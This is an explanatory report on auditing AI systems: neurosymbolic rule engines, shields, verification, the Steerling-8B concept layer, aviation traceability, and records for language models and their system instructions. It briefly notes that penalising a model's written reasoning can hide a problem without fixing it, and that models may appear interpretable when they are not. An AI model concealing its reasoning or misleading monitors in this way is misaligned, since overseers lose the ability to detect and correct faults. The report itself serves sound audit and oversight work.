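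4. Ordinary code checks that the value is of the right type, such as a date where the question calls for one.
5. The engine records the value and updates the list of open questions. When no obligatory question remains, it gives the conclusion that follows from the rules.

The assistant asks the user to confirm any value it has inferred for a different question. It shows its interpretation of the current answer below the reply, with a button for changing it, but doesn't ask for confirmation.

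In this design, the language model cannot skip an obligatory question or reach a conclusion the rules don't allow, but it can still record the wrong value. If the user replies "only at weekends" and the model records "No", the engine will apply the guidance correctly to the wrong facts. The model does not report how confident it is, so the program can't flag doubtful interpretations for review. Users can correct a mistake they notice, but someone who has misunderstood the question may think the wrong value is right.

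Nobody yet knows how often this happens. Chalkidis and colleagues report no accuracy figures, but plan to test the assistant on invented cases that case workers have reviewed. They also plan to add a function that explains why a case ended as it did, although the engine already keeps an ordered log. They say the graphs become hard to follow beyond 20 to 30 activities, so even the symbolic half of the system may be readable only for fairly short guidance.

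### How well the translation works

*Machina Pauliana*, the Dutch insolvency project, tested a similar system on a law that lets an insolvency practitioner undo pre-bankruptcy transactions that harmed creditors. A language model fills in 15 yes-or-no values and dates, and rules written in Catala use them to determine the verdict. With each of the three models tested, the system reached the correct verdict in six or seven of ten cases. Ten cases are too few to distinguish a system that is right 40% of the time from one that is right almost 90% of the time, and most of them came from a journal that selects legally interesting cases.

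The errors are more informative than the score. In one case, all three models judged that nobody had proved the debtor knew the transaction would harm creditors, so the rules produced the wrong result, that the transaction should stand. The court had treated the debtor's knowledge as established because the other side had not disputed it properly, which was hard to infer from the facts the models received. One model also wrote that a transaction from 2005 fell within a year of a bankruptcy in 2009. The rules' date check rejected this, but the written explanation still contained the mistake, so a reader would have seen a reason that the system had not used.

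A chain of inputs can fail often even if each input is fairly reliable. If each of 15 values were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 15 would be right in only 46% of cases (0.95¹⁵). Not every wrong value changes the verdict, but the trace an auditor reads would contain at least one error in more than half of cases.

*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison on US tax cases. Language models either answered directly, with the statutes in front of them, or translated the facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, which then applied human-written rules. In some cases they had to determine how much tax a person owed, and in others whether a statement followed from the case. The table gives the share of correct answers for four of the twelve models.

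| Model | Tax owed: direct | Tax owed: Prolog | Yes-or-no: direct | Yes-or-no: Prolog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 82.3% | 83.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.2% | 85.4% | 89.3% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.3% | 83.3% | 93.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.3% | 87.5% | 94.9% | 86.8% |

With Prolog, all twelve models calculated tax more accurately but did worse on yes-or-no questions. The losses were mainly on questions without arithmetic, such as whether someone counts as a dependant, where a model has to fit an untidy situation into a fixed vocabulary. Stronger models also gained much less on calculations. Accuracy may therefore become a weaker reason to use a rule engine as models improve, although an auditor could still want one for its trace.

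The hybrids lost less accuracy when the researchers changed the test. After they altered numbers in both the cases and the tax rules, GPT-5's accuracy on yes-or-no questions involving arithmetic fell from 98% to 73% when it answered directly, but stayed at 95% when it used Prolog. Kordjamshidi and colleagues attribute drops like this partly to models having memorised the original test, which is public. The comparison favours Prolog in one way, because the researchers calculated the new correct answers by running the same Prolog rules. It therefore measures how well models translate facts, and assumes that people encoded the law correctly.

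A rule engine can also return no answer when a translation into code fails to run or fails a check. In one study, GPT-5 got 76% of tax calculations right and 24% wrong when answering directly. With Prolog and rules written by people, it got 50% right and 2% wrong, and gave no answer to the other 48%. The combined system could be better for a tax office with enough staff to handle the unanswered cases.

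Language models can also write the rules. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) describe an engine built by their company, Aethis, in which a language model drafts rules from legal texts and a logic solver applies them. They tested it on nested exceptions, such as a rule that requires a deposit unless the applicant owns a home, but still requires one if that home is already security for another loan. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 such questions about an invented spacecraft law. They repeated the other seven questions ten times each, and it got them wrong every time. By April, most of these failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. An organisation that tested the model in March would therefore have had results that no longer described the system it was using.

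The engine answered all 225 of the company's own questions correctly, but this only means that it agreed with the encoded rules that served as the answer key. It was also significantly more accurate than each of three language models on 949 cases from LegalBench, an outside collection of legal tasks. This is better evidence, though the company chose which nine tasks to use. Simpson and colleagues argue that the engine moves uncertainty from individual decisions, where nobody sees it, to the specification, where people can review it. That is an advantage if someone reviews it. A mistake in the specification affects everyone the specification covers, as with Robodebt, but people only have to find and correct it once.

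### Penalties, hard checks and shields

When rules check a network, they can do so during training or each time the network runs. During training, the bank could penalise its network for breaking the specification that one missed payment must never be enough to refuse an application:

training loss = prediction error + λ × number of violations

The training procedure minimises the total, so it can accept an increase in one term for a larger decrease in the other. If four forbidden refusals reduce the prediction error by 6, they lower the total whenever λ is below 1.5. A higher λ could eliminate every violation on the training data, but the network could still make a forbidden refusal when a future applicant has a combination of facts that did not appear in that data.

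*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encouraging compliance in this way from enforcing it. The bank can enforce the specification with the rule from the first section, which sends any refusal based on a single missed payment to a member of staff. As long as the rule has the right facts about the applicant, it blocks every automatic refusal of this kind, whatever the network's weights are.

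A *shield* applies the same idea to a system that takes a series of actions. Before each action, it uses a model of the environment and a specification of what is unsafe to check whether the action could lead to an unsafe situation. If so, it blocks the action or substitutes a safe one. Shields can also operate during training, when a robot learning by trial and error might otherwise injure someone.

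Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is v²/2a = 400/10 = 40 metres, so the shield applies the brakes when an obstacle is 40 metres ahead. If the road is wet and the car can slow down by only 4 metres per second every second, it needs 50 metres. The shield will still brake at 40 metres, as its designers specified, and the car will hit the obstacle. Assuming a wet road at all times avoids this collision, but the car will then brake too early on dry days. Shields also depend on sensors, which often rely on neural networks themselves, to detect the obstacle and measure its distance.

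In offices, the rules more often concern procedure. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) discusses drug factories, where staff must investigate every deviation from the manufacturing process. In the proposed design, a process model determines the next step and a language model carries it out. When classifying a deviation, the language model must return "minor", "major" or "critical", and "critical" always triggers a notification to the regulator. The language model can't skip an approval, and no one can both investigate a problem and approve the remedy.

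Rombach and colleagues want to prevent violations instead of detecting them afterwards, because in a regulated factory a violation counts against the company even if a monitor catches it. But the process model cannot be used to check whether "minor" was the right classification. If a contaminated batch of medicine were classified as minor, the label would pass the check, and nobody would be notified because nothing had been marked critical. A rule such as "the remedy must address the cause of the problem" would be far more useful than a check on permitted words, but no formal method can verify it. Rombach and colleagues suggest escalating a case to a person when the language model is uncertain, which helps only if its uncertainty is a reliable sign of error. The section on records covers similar checks on agents' tool calls.

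### Proof checkers and verified networks

Combining an opaque network with an explicit check works particularly well for mathematical proof. Lean is a programming language in which people or language models can write proofs, and its checker confirms that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. An auditor doesn't need to know how a language model found a proof, because a flawed proof fails the check. Marra and colleagues give Lean-based systems and AlphaProof as prominent examples of this combination.

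A proof checker such as Lean confirms only the statement it receives. Suppose a language model is asked to prove that a bank's lending software never refuses an applicant who meets certain conditions, but a typing error requires the applicant's debts to be both below 35% and above 40% of income. No applicant can meet those conditions, so the statement is true of any software. Lean would accept the proof, but the bank would learn nothing from it about its lending.

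Formal verification applies proof to the network itself. A person chooses a set X of inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs, and a program tries to prove that

for every x in X, f(x) is in S

where f is the network. Testing can examine only some of the inputs in X, while a proof covers all of them, even if there are infinitely many.

A single unit is easy to verify. The unit in the first section multiplied the number of missed payments by 0.8, the debt ratio by 1.5 and the years in the job by −0.2. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a total above 1, and wants to prove that it never refuses applicants with one missed payment, debts of at most 35% of income and at least two years in the job. The highest possible total for this group is 0.8 + 1.5 × 0.35 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.925, which is below 1, so this one calculation proves that the bank refuses none of them.

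The difficulty grows when units feed into one another. Each unit outputs its total if that total is positive and zero otherwise, so 30 units that could each do either can produce about a billion combinations, each of which might need its own calculation. Tracking only the lowest and highest value each unit could have is faster, but the resulting ranges can be too wide. For example, if two units always output the same number between 0 and 1 and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −1 to 1. The program must then split the problem into smaller cases, and it may run out of time before finding a proof or a violation.

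*A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the progress of tools that prove how a neural network will behave, from Reluplex in 2017 through Marabou to Beta-CROWN in 2021. Such tools can prove, for example, that an aircraft's collision-avoidance network always orders a turn when another aircraft comes too close. According to the survey, the difficulty of these proofs grows exponentially with a network's depth and width, so the tools cannot handle modern language models without major simplifications.

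Even with unlimited computing power, designers would still have to define X. "Another aircraft within 500 metres" is easy to define if the inputs are distances and speeds. But if the input is a photograph, nobody can write down which combinations of pixels contain a pedestrian, so nobody can precisely specify the rule that a car must stop for every pedestrian. Designers can specify what the car should do when a network reports a pedestrian, but then they rely on the network to report pedestrians correctly.

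### Concept bottlenecks and Steerling-8B

A *concept bottleneck* is a layer of named concepts through which a network must pass its information. A network that reads bank statements might have to estimate "missed payment", "regular salary" and "heavy gambling", and then calculate the refusal risk from those three numbers alone. Its developers train it both to match labels for the concepts and to predict the final outcome. A loan officer who sees that the network has wrongly detected a missed payment can set that concept to zero and recalculate the risk. However, someone has to supply the labels, and the network loses any useful information the named concepts don't cover.

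Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, keeps the extra information by adding two more channels. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. Just before the model chooses a token, it splits its internal numbers h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a sum of directions for named concepts, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The second part, u, is a similar sum for concepts that the model found by itself and nobody has named. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. The score for a possible next token y is then

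score(y) = k·W + u·W + ε·W

where W holds the weights for that token. If the concept "consumer credit" has an activation of 0.9 and its direction is worth 2 points to the word "loan", it contributes 1.8 points. Switching the concept off while keeping everything else fixed lowers the score at that position by exactly 1.8.

However, the exactness shows less than it seems to. An ordinary language model's final scores add up in the same way, so researchers can calculate an equally exact breakdown for it after training. Because ε is h minus the other two parts, the sum would be exact for any set of concepts, including meaningless ones. Madsen and colleagues recognise that the breakdown would explain almost nothing if the residual carried most of the information, so during training they randomly drop parts of the residual and penalise the model for leaving information there.

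*Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' announcement of the model, reports that over 84% of the contribution to token scores comes through concepts, and that removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks. But these figures combine about 33,000 named concepts with about 100,000 unnamed ones. Part of the training teaches the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever the named ones leave out, so one would expect a small residual whether or not people can understand the concepts. An auditor would learn more from the share that comes from named concepts alone.

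The quality of the concepts' names also matters. A language model tagged 44 million passages of text. The developers grouped the tags into concepts and trained another model to label the rest of the training data. To test the names, they showed people lists of words typical of 100 concepts. People found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and found the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. Participants then rated names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who or what wrote them. Machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people averaged 3.50. The machine-written names seem about as good as people could write, but some of the concepts may have no clear meaning.

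The measured loss in capability is fairly small. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models also differ in data and design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained series of smaller models with and without the layer, and found that it reduced performance by a small amount that stayed constant as the models grew. This is better evidence, but it comes from the company that sells the approach and doesn't cover models as large as today's leading ones.

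A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Similarly, training that penalises a model's written reasoning can remove the evidence of a problem without fixing the problem. The objection is too strong for the model's final step, because each concept's contribution is part of the score. It is more convincing when applied to what the concepts mean and to the long calculation before them.

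A concept can carry information beyond what its name describes, which researchers call *concept leakage*. Suppose the bank's network gives "missed payment" an activation of 0.9 for applicants from one postcode and 0.8 for applicants from another. A reader would take both to mean yes, but the next layer can use the difference to treat the two postcodes differently. Madsen and colleagues describe a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender. The breakdown would correctly predict what happens when someone changes the concept, but the concept's name would still mislead the reader about why.

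To reduce leakage, the training procedure often replaces the model's own activations with the correct labels, so that the later layer can't rely on hidden differences. It does this less often as training goes on, because the finished model has to work without the labels, so some pressure to leak returns. Another part of the training is meant to keep the unnamed concepts from duplicating the named ones, but it only removes linear correlation, which can be zero even when one quantity depends entirely on another. For example, if a quantity is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its correlation with its square is zero.

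The breakdown also doesn't explain why a concept was active. Most of the model's calculation takes place before the concept layer, in a network as opaque as any other. Madsen and colleagues say that "inherently interpretable" refers to particular questions about the output and does not mean that people can understand the whole model. People also can't necessarily control the model's behavior by adjusting a named concept. In the patient-safety study described earlier, switching off random concepts in Steerling-8B corrected more missed hazards than switching off hazard-related ones.

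### Right answers from the wrong symbols

A system can follow its rules and give correct answers even when its symbols don't mean what people think they mean. Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system with the rule that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The system is trained only on whether stopping was correct, and it learns to represent pedestrians as red lights.

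| Scene | Correct symbols | Learned symbols | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red light only | Red light | Red light | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian | Red light | Stop |
| Both | Red light, pedestrian | Red light | Stop |
| Neither | None | None | Go |

The car's decision is correct in every row, so testing its decisions would not reveal the problem. Then an engineer reuses the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians. The ambulance's rules are also correct, but it drives at a pedestrian because the network classifies the pedestrian as a red light.

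In another example, a network receives three images of handwritten digits and must label them so that the first two labels add up to the third. It is not given the correct label for any image. It can satisfy the rule every time by labelling every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

A single image that someone has correctly labelled as a 1 is enough to exclude this solution, provided the network labels each digit consistently and the training examples include every possible sum up to 9. Let g(d) be the label that the network gives to images of the digit d. The rule requires g(a) + g(b) = g(a + b), so g(0) must be 0, g(2) must be twice g(1), and so on up to g(9) = 9 × g(1). Labels can't exceed 9, so g(1) is either 0 or 1. This leaves only the intended solution and the one that labels everything 0, and the labelled image rules out the second. Realistic tasks have far more symbols and weaker rules,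 and nobody can usually list all the unintended solutions.

Shortcuts can make an explanation false even when both the decision and the trace look right. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy or court judgment for debt, and its network reports bankruptcies as court judgments. The bank correctly refuses an applicant who has a recent bankruptcy but no court judgment, and the rule engine accurately records that it applied the rule about court judgments. The bank's letter then cites a judgment that doesn't exist, and the applicant may spend weeks trying to have it removed from the records.

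Designers can reduce shortcuts by labelling the intermediate symbols, adding rules that make wrong meanings inconsistent, or letting users correct symbols directly. Marra and colleagues consider each of these a partial solution. Labels are expensive, and if a pretrained model supplies them, the system may inherit that model's errors. Shortcuts are still easier to detect in hybrids than in ordinary networks, because auditors can inspect the symbols. For example, an auditor can show the driving system a pedestrian beside a green light and see that it reports a red light.

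### Are hybrids auditable by design?

Guo and colleagues argue that audits of high-stakes systems need three capabilities: verification (proving that a system follows a rule), traceability (reconstructing the reasoning behind a decision), and correction (changing the system's behaviour without retraining it). They favour hybrids, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, because they think ordinary networks lack the structure to provide these capabilities efficiently and purely symbolic systems are difficult to build at scale. Their survey is more useful for learning what hybrids are designed to do than for judging whether they succeed. It included only studies that proposed or evaluated hybrids for at least one of these purposes, so it could not show how often auditors manage just as well without them.

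The argument for explicit rules is strongest when a system needs correcting. When a tax threshold changes, an official can edit one line of a rule engine and predict the effect. The Prolog systems in the tax study remained accurate after such changes. A bank that finds a bad rule can remove it the same day. But if the network misreads statements from one credit union, editing the rules will not fix the network.

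Traceability covers only part of the system. Marra and colleagues describe hybrids as typically interpretable by design if their symbolic reasoning is not too complex and each symbol has the same meaning in the network and the rules. They point out that the resulting explanations are faithful to the symbolic calculation but don't explain how the network produced its symbols. For that step, an auditor still needs the methods of the previous two sections, despite their limits. The trace narrows the search, since the auditor can ask why the network detected a missed payment instead of why the whole system refused a loan, and that question is easier to settle because someone can check the bank statement.

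Verification has a similar limit, because a guarantee applies only to what the specification covers. A bank can prove that one missed payment never leads to a refusal and still discriminate through the debt ratio. Fairness is too vague to check directly, so the bank has to choose a narrower requirement, and that choice also needs an audit. Incorrect or overly strict rules can also make a system worse, as Marra and colleagues warn, and a hard check will enforce them as reliably as good rules.

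An auditor of the bank's hybrid could begin by having people read several hundred statements and comparing their findings with the symbols the network extracted. The auditor should make this comparison separately for different groups of customers. If the network wrongly reports a missed payment for 1% of statements in the usual format and 5% of those from a bank popular with recent immigrants, customers in the second group will be five times as likely to have a false missed payment on record. The rule engine will treat both groups identically, so its trace will not show the difference.

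## Tracing behaviour back to design choices and training data

Suppose the auditor finds that the bank's network does report false missed payments five times as often for customers of the bank popular with recent immigrants. The training data may have contained few statements in that bank's format, someone may have labelled them carelessly, or an update last month may have introduced the fault. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a different person is responsible for it. To identify the cause, the auditor needs records that link the system's behaviour to the design choices and data behind it. Aircraft engineers have kept such records for decades.

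### Requirements traceability in aircraft software

Aviation authorities approve most commercial aircraft software under a standard called DO-178C. Developers must link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. For the most critical software, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) lists four levels in this chain: system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code.

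Suppose a system requirement is that an alarm must sound if the aircraft descends below 800 feet with its landing gear up. On one flight, the alarm stays silent at 750 feet. An investigator follows the links forwards from that requirement. If a low-level requirement has 700 feet, someone made a mistake when working out the details. If it has 800 but the code has 700, the programmer made the mistake, and the investigator can check why the linked test missed it. If the figure is 800 at every step, the software may have received the wrong altitude, and the investigator checks the sensor next.

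The investigator can also work backwards from the code to the requirement. For example, a line of code might silence the alarm when the wing flaps are up. If the line is linked to a requirement, the investigator can read the requirement and ask whether it makes sense. If it isn't, the authorities count the missing link as a fault in the developer's application for approval, even if the code works correctly. *SWE-052*, a page of NASA's software handbook, describes how gaps in the links reveal unwritten functions, unrequested code and untested requirements. Engineers also use the links before they change a requirement, to find the code and tests that the change affects.

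However, complete links do not show that the requirements are right. Flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down in two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The software largely did what its designers had specified, but as with Robodebt, the rule itself was faulty, because it let the software act on a single sensor, which was giving false readings.

### Why learned behaviour breaks the links

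Now suppose a neural network learns from recorded flights when to sound the alarm. Nobody writes "800" anywhere, and each weight contributes a little to many behaviours. An investigator can't usefully trace a particular weight to a requirement, and there is no line of code to correct.

Code tests are also less informative for neural networks. Aircraft developers measure which parts of their code run during testing, because a part that never runs either lacks a test or has no purpose. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all of a network's units to some degree. A single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage while showing almost nothing about how the network handles other inputs.

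Traceability breaks down mainly because a neural network's logic comes from patterns in data instead of written requirements, as Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, point out. Zietsman attributes the breakdown to non-determinism, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. Many chatbots are non-deterministic, but a small network with fixed weights can give the same answer every time and still have no link between its weights and its requirements.

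### What European aviation guidance asks for instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) still expects developers to write requirements for the system as a whole. For the learned part, it wants evidence about the data and the training process, an approach it calls learning assurance. Under EASA's March 2024 concept paper, developers should define the conditions in which the network will operate and show that the data represents them. They should be able to trace the data from its source through every processing step. They should also use separate datasets to train the network, adjust it and run the final test.

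If an alarm network failed over mountains, an investigator could use these records to check how many training flights crossed mountains. If only 12 out of 50,000 did, the shortage is a likely but unproven cause. To test this, the developer would have to add mountain flights, retrain the network and see whether the failure disappeared. In ordinary software, the investigator can find the wrong number by reading the code.

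If a developer uses open-source data or buys data from a supplier, the concept paper also lets the developer treat a later stage as the origin of the chain, provided that it explains how the source was managed before then. This is practical, but an error made before that stage may be impossible to trace.

EASA seems aware that this evidence is weaker. It plans to start by rejecting learned components at the two highest levels of criticality, where a failure could destroy the aircraft or seriously injure people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is proceeding one application at a time. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the FAA and Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, agreed on the evidence needed to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. They chose this function partly because a mistake would do little harm, since the pilot decides whether to follow the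 advice.

The European rules are not yet final. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not yet published its responses as of September, and that a second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds symbolic AI, systems that learn by trial and error, and operations with no human present. An industry standard, ED-324, is due at the end of 2026, but EUROCAE, which is drafting it, doesn't expect to publish the supporting information until June 2027.

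### The records behind a language model

A language model has a longer chain than the alarm network, and several organisations may each control part of it. The developer first trains a base model on a huge collection of text. The developer or a customer may then *fine-tune* it by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset.

| Link | Record that preserves it | What an investigator loses without it |
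| --- | --- | --- |
| Data sources | Datasheet | Which groups, periods or formats were missing, and whether the developer was allowed to use the data |
| Filtering | The filter's code, and version numbers for the data before and after | What the developer removed |
| Training run | Code version, settings and saved copies of the weights | When a behaviour first appeared |
| Fine-tuning | Version of the added data, instructions to human raters, and approval to use both | Whether a habit came from the base model or from later training |
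| Evaluation and release | Model card, test results and release approval | What the developer knew at the time, and which uses it intended |
| System instructions | A dated copy of every version, with its author and purpose | What the operator told the model to do |
| Deployed version | Exact version identifier and deployment record | Which model gave a particular answer |

*Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), proposed that every dataset come with answers to a standard list of questions, such as who collected it and how, what is missing, and what it should not be used for. A datasheet for the bank's statements might show that only 200 of the 100,000 came from the bank popular with immigrants. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed a similar document for trained models, giving their intended uses and test results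 for different groups.

A datasheet can be accurate and still mislead if it describes the data before filtering. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, a collection of web pages used to train many language models. C4's creators had removed every page that contained a word on a list of offensive terms. The filter removed 42% of the documents that a classifier identified as African American English, compared with about 6% of those it identified as white-aligned English. The researchers could measure this because the word list was public. If the list had been secret, outsiders might have noticed that models handled African American English badly without being able to trace the problem to the filter.

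Version identifiers are useful only if they change whenever the model does. In the tests of an invented spacecraft law described in the previous section, most of a model's failures disappeared within a month, although its name stayed the same. A record that gives only the product's name would not distinguish the earlier version from the later one. A checksum, a short code calculated from the model's files, would, because any change to the files almost certainly changes the code. Customers who rent a model over the internet can't calculate a checksum themselves and have to rely on the provider to identify the version.

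Datasheets and model cards also describe a dataset or model at only one point in time. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that people usually compile them by hand at release. It argues that organisations should also record each change as it happens, who approved it and any exceptions they allowed. Software teams already record many technical changes automatically, but those records often omit the approvals.

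### System instructions

The operator of a language model usually adds *system instructions*, text that the model receives before the user's message. A bank might write "Explain our mortgages, but do not recommend a specific product." An auditor can read these instructions far more easily than a list of weights. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes how a US executive order on government use of AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models both treat system instructions as something to inspect or regulate.

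Auditors often have difficulty getting the right text. According to Neumann and colleagues, most providers keep their instructions confidential, and many tell their models not to reveal them. Operators can also change the text within minutes, often in response to a problem. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and the company then began to publish them. An auditor who had read the instructions a week earlier or a week later would have learned little about the incident.

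Several layers of instructions may also apply at once. The model's provider sets rules that nobody else can override, the bank adds its own, and a user may have saved personal preferences. Each party may not see what the others wrote. If the provider instructs the model always to offer a concrete next step, that instruction might undermine the bank's rule against recommendations, and nobody at the bank would know why.

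Even the complete text of the system instructions does not show how the model behaves. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what system instructions can achieve. Some studies report that stating a value reduces unsafe answers, while others find that models remain unsafe for some uses despite explicit instructions. An auditor should therefore treat an instruction as a specification and test whether the model follows it. To test the bank's rule, the auditor could send the same 500 mortgage questions with and without the instruction and count how often the model recommends a product. If it does so 200 times without the instruction and 40 times with it, the instruction helps considerably, but the bank is still breaking its own rule.

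Zietsman proposes applying aviation's discipline to the text of the instructions, which people can check even when they can't trace the model's behaviour. Operators currently don't have to write down what counts as success, how anyone will verify it or when the instructions expire. Requiring them to do so would give auditors a clearer standard, although well-written instructions can still fail. The most useful part is probably the expiry rule, adapted from how aviation approves software tools. If a tool's environment changes, its approval lapses unless the developer shows that the change doesn't matter. Under a similar rule, a bank that switched to a new base model would have to repeat its 500 questions before relying on the old instructions.

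### The mortgage assistant

Ojewale and colleagues use an invented case to show how the records fit together. A bank fine-tunes a provider's language model on customer service transcripts and mortgage policies to create an assistant that answers customers' questions. The bank first releases it to some web and mobile users. Months later, a customer complains that the assistant recommended a mortgage that the bank's underwriters then judged unsuitable for the customer's income. The bank wants to know whether the assistant was working within its approved limits.

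| Question | Record that answers it |
| --- | --- |
| Which version answered the customer? | Deployment record for that channel and date, and the record of which users had access |
| Under which settings? | Log of changes to the system instructions, the settings that control how varied the answers are, and the connection to the product catalogue |
| What had the bank trained it on? | Fine-tuning record, with the versions of the data and code and the test results |
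| Who allowed it? | Approvals and waivers, each with a name, a reason and any conditions |

Suppose the customer used the assistant on 14 March. The deployment record shows that version 3 had been live for mobile users since 1 March. The approval, signed by the head of the model risk committee, allowed the assistant to explain products but not to recommend them. The settings log shows that an engineer deleted the sentence about recommendations on 10 March, after users complained that the assistant was evasive. There is no approval for that change. Without these records, the bank would have to reconstruct the same facts from configuration files, old emails and people's memories.

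Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that the records show the order of events but not whether one caused another. Version 3 might have recommended the same mortgage with the deleted sentence in place. To find out, the bank would have to restore the old instructions and ask the customer's question again many times. It would also need the product catalogue as it stood on 14 March. If the bank has since overwritten the catalogue, it can't tell whether the assistant ignored an income limit or never received it.

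There is still little evidence that such records help. Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version of their recording software, which shows that developers can add it to common tools with little effort. They did not test whether investigators using it find the causes of real incidents faster or more often. The next section covers how to record individual conversations and protect the records from tampering.

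### Which training data produced an output?

If the assistant learned from old transcripts to recommend unsuitable mortgages, the bank will want to know which transcripts were responsible. *Training-data attribution* tries to measure how much each training example contributed to a particular output. The most direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Retraining a large language model once can cost many millions of dollars, so researchers estimate the effect of removing an example instead.

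The classic estimate uses *influence functions*, a tool from statistics that Koh and Liang (2017) applied to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. For a model trained on n examples, the effect of removing example z on an output f is roughly

change in f ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L(z) is the model's error on the example, and ∇L(z) measures how that error changes as each weight changes. H measures how sharply the average error curves around the trained weights. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts ∇L(z) into an estimate of how far the weights would move if the model were trained without the example, and ∇f converts that movement into a change in the output.

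In a very simple case, a model has one weight and predicts the same number of missed payments for everyone. Three customers in its training data missed 1, 2 and 6 payments. If the error is half the squared difference, the best prediction is the average, 3. For the third customer, ∇L is 3 − 6 = −3, while H and ∇f are both 1. The formula estimates that removing this customer would change the prediction by −3/3 = −1, to 2. Retraining gives 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The estimate improves as the dataset grows, because each customer has less effect on the prediction. With 1,000 customers and the same average, removing a customer who missed 6 payments changes the prediction by −0.003000 according to the formula and −0.003003 after retraining.

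The calculation is much harder for large networks. H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 8 billion weights it would contain 64 billion billion numbers, and researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a point of minimum error, which is rarely true of large networks.

How well the estimates match real retraining depends on the model. Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 for a small image network. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), by Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi, found that estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. *MAGIC* (2025), by Ilyas and Engstrom, reports that existing methods' predictions for large models often correlate only weakly with the actual effect of removing data. Its own method is far more accurate in tests on small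 image models and fine-tuned language models. However, the method has to work backwards through the entire training run for each output, which requires the developer's full training records and a lot of computing. Nobody has checked any of these methods by repeatedly retraining a leading commercial model.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) estimated which training passages most influenced the outputs of models with up to 52 billion weights. The most influential passages often shared phrases with the output in smaller models, but tended to share its theme in the largest ones. Influence was also spread over many passages, so an auditor will often find that no single document caused an answer.

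Another approach is to search the training data for text that matches a model's answer. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training data. It searches trillions of tokens within seconds for word-for-word matches, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and shows the documents that contain them, most relevant first. This can reveal that a model has copied a passage or repeated a false claim from a website. But Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output.

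A sentence in the assistant's answer might appear word for word in 1,000 old transcripts, yet deleting any one of them would change almost nothing. A few other transcripts, in which staff always ended by recommending a product, might have led the model to do the same. Text matching would miss these because they concern car loans and share no sentence with the answer.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* by searching the 160 billion tokens used to train a model with 8 billion weights. An ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact the model had produced, while an influence-based method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to produce it. They tested that influence by training the model briefly on each passage. A copyright lawyer might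 want the passages that state the fact, while an engineer trying to correct the model might want the ones that influenced it. Guide Labs also advertises a way to trace Steerling-8B's outputs to its training data.

### How much developers disclose

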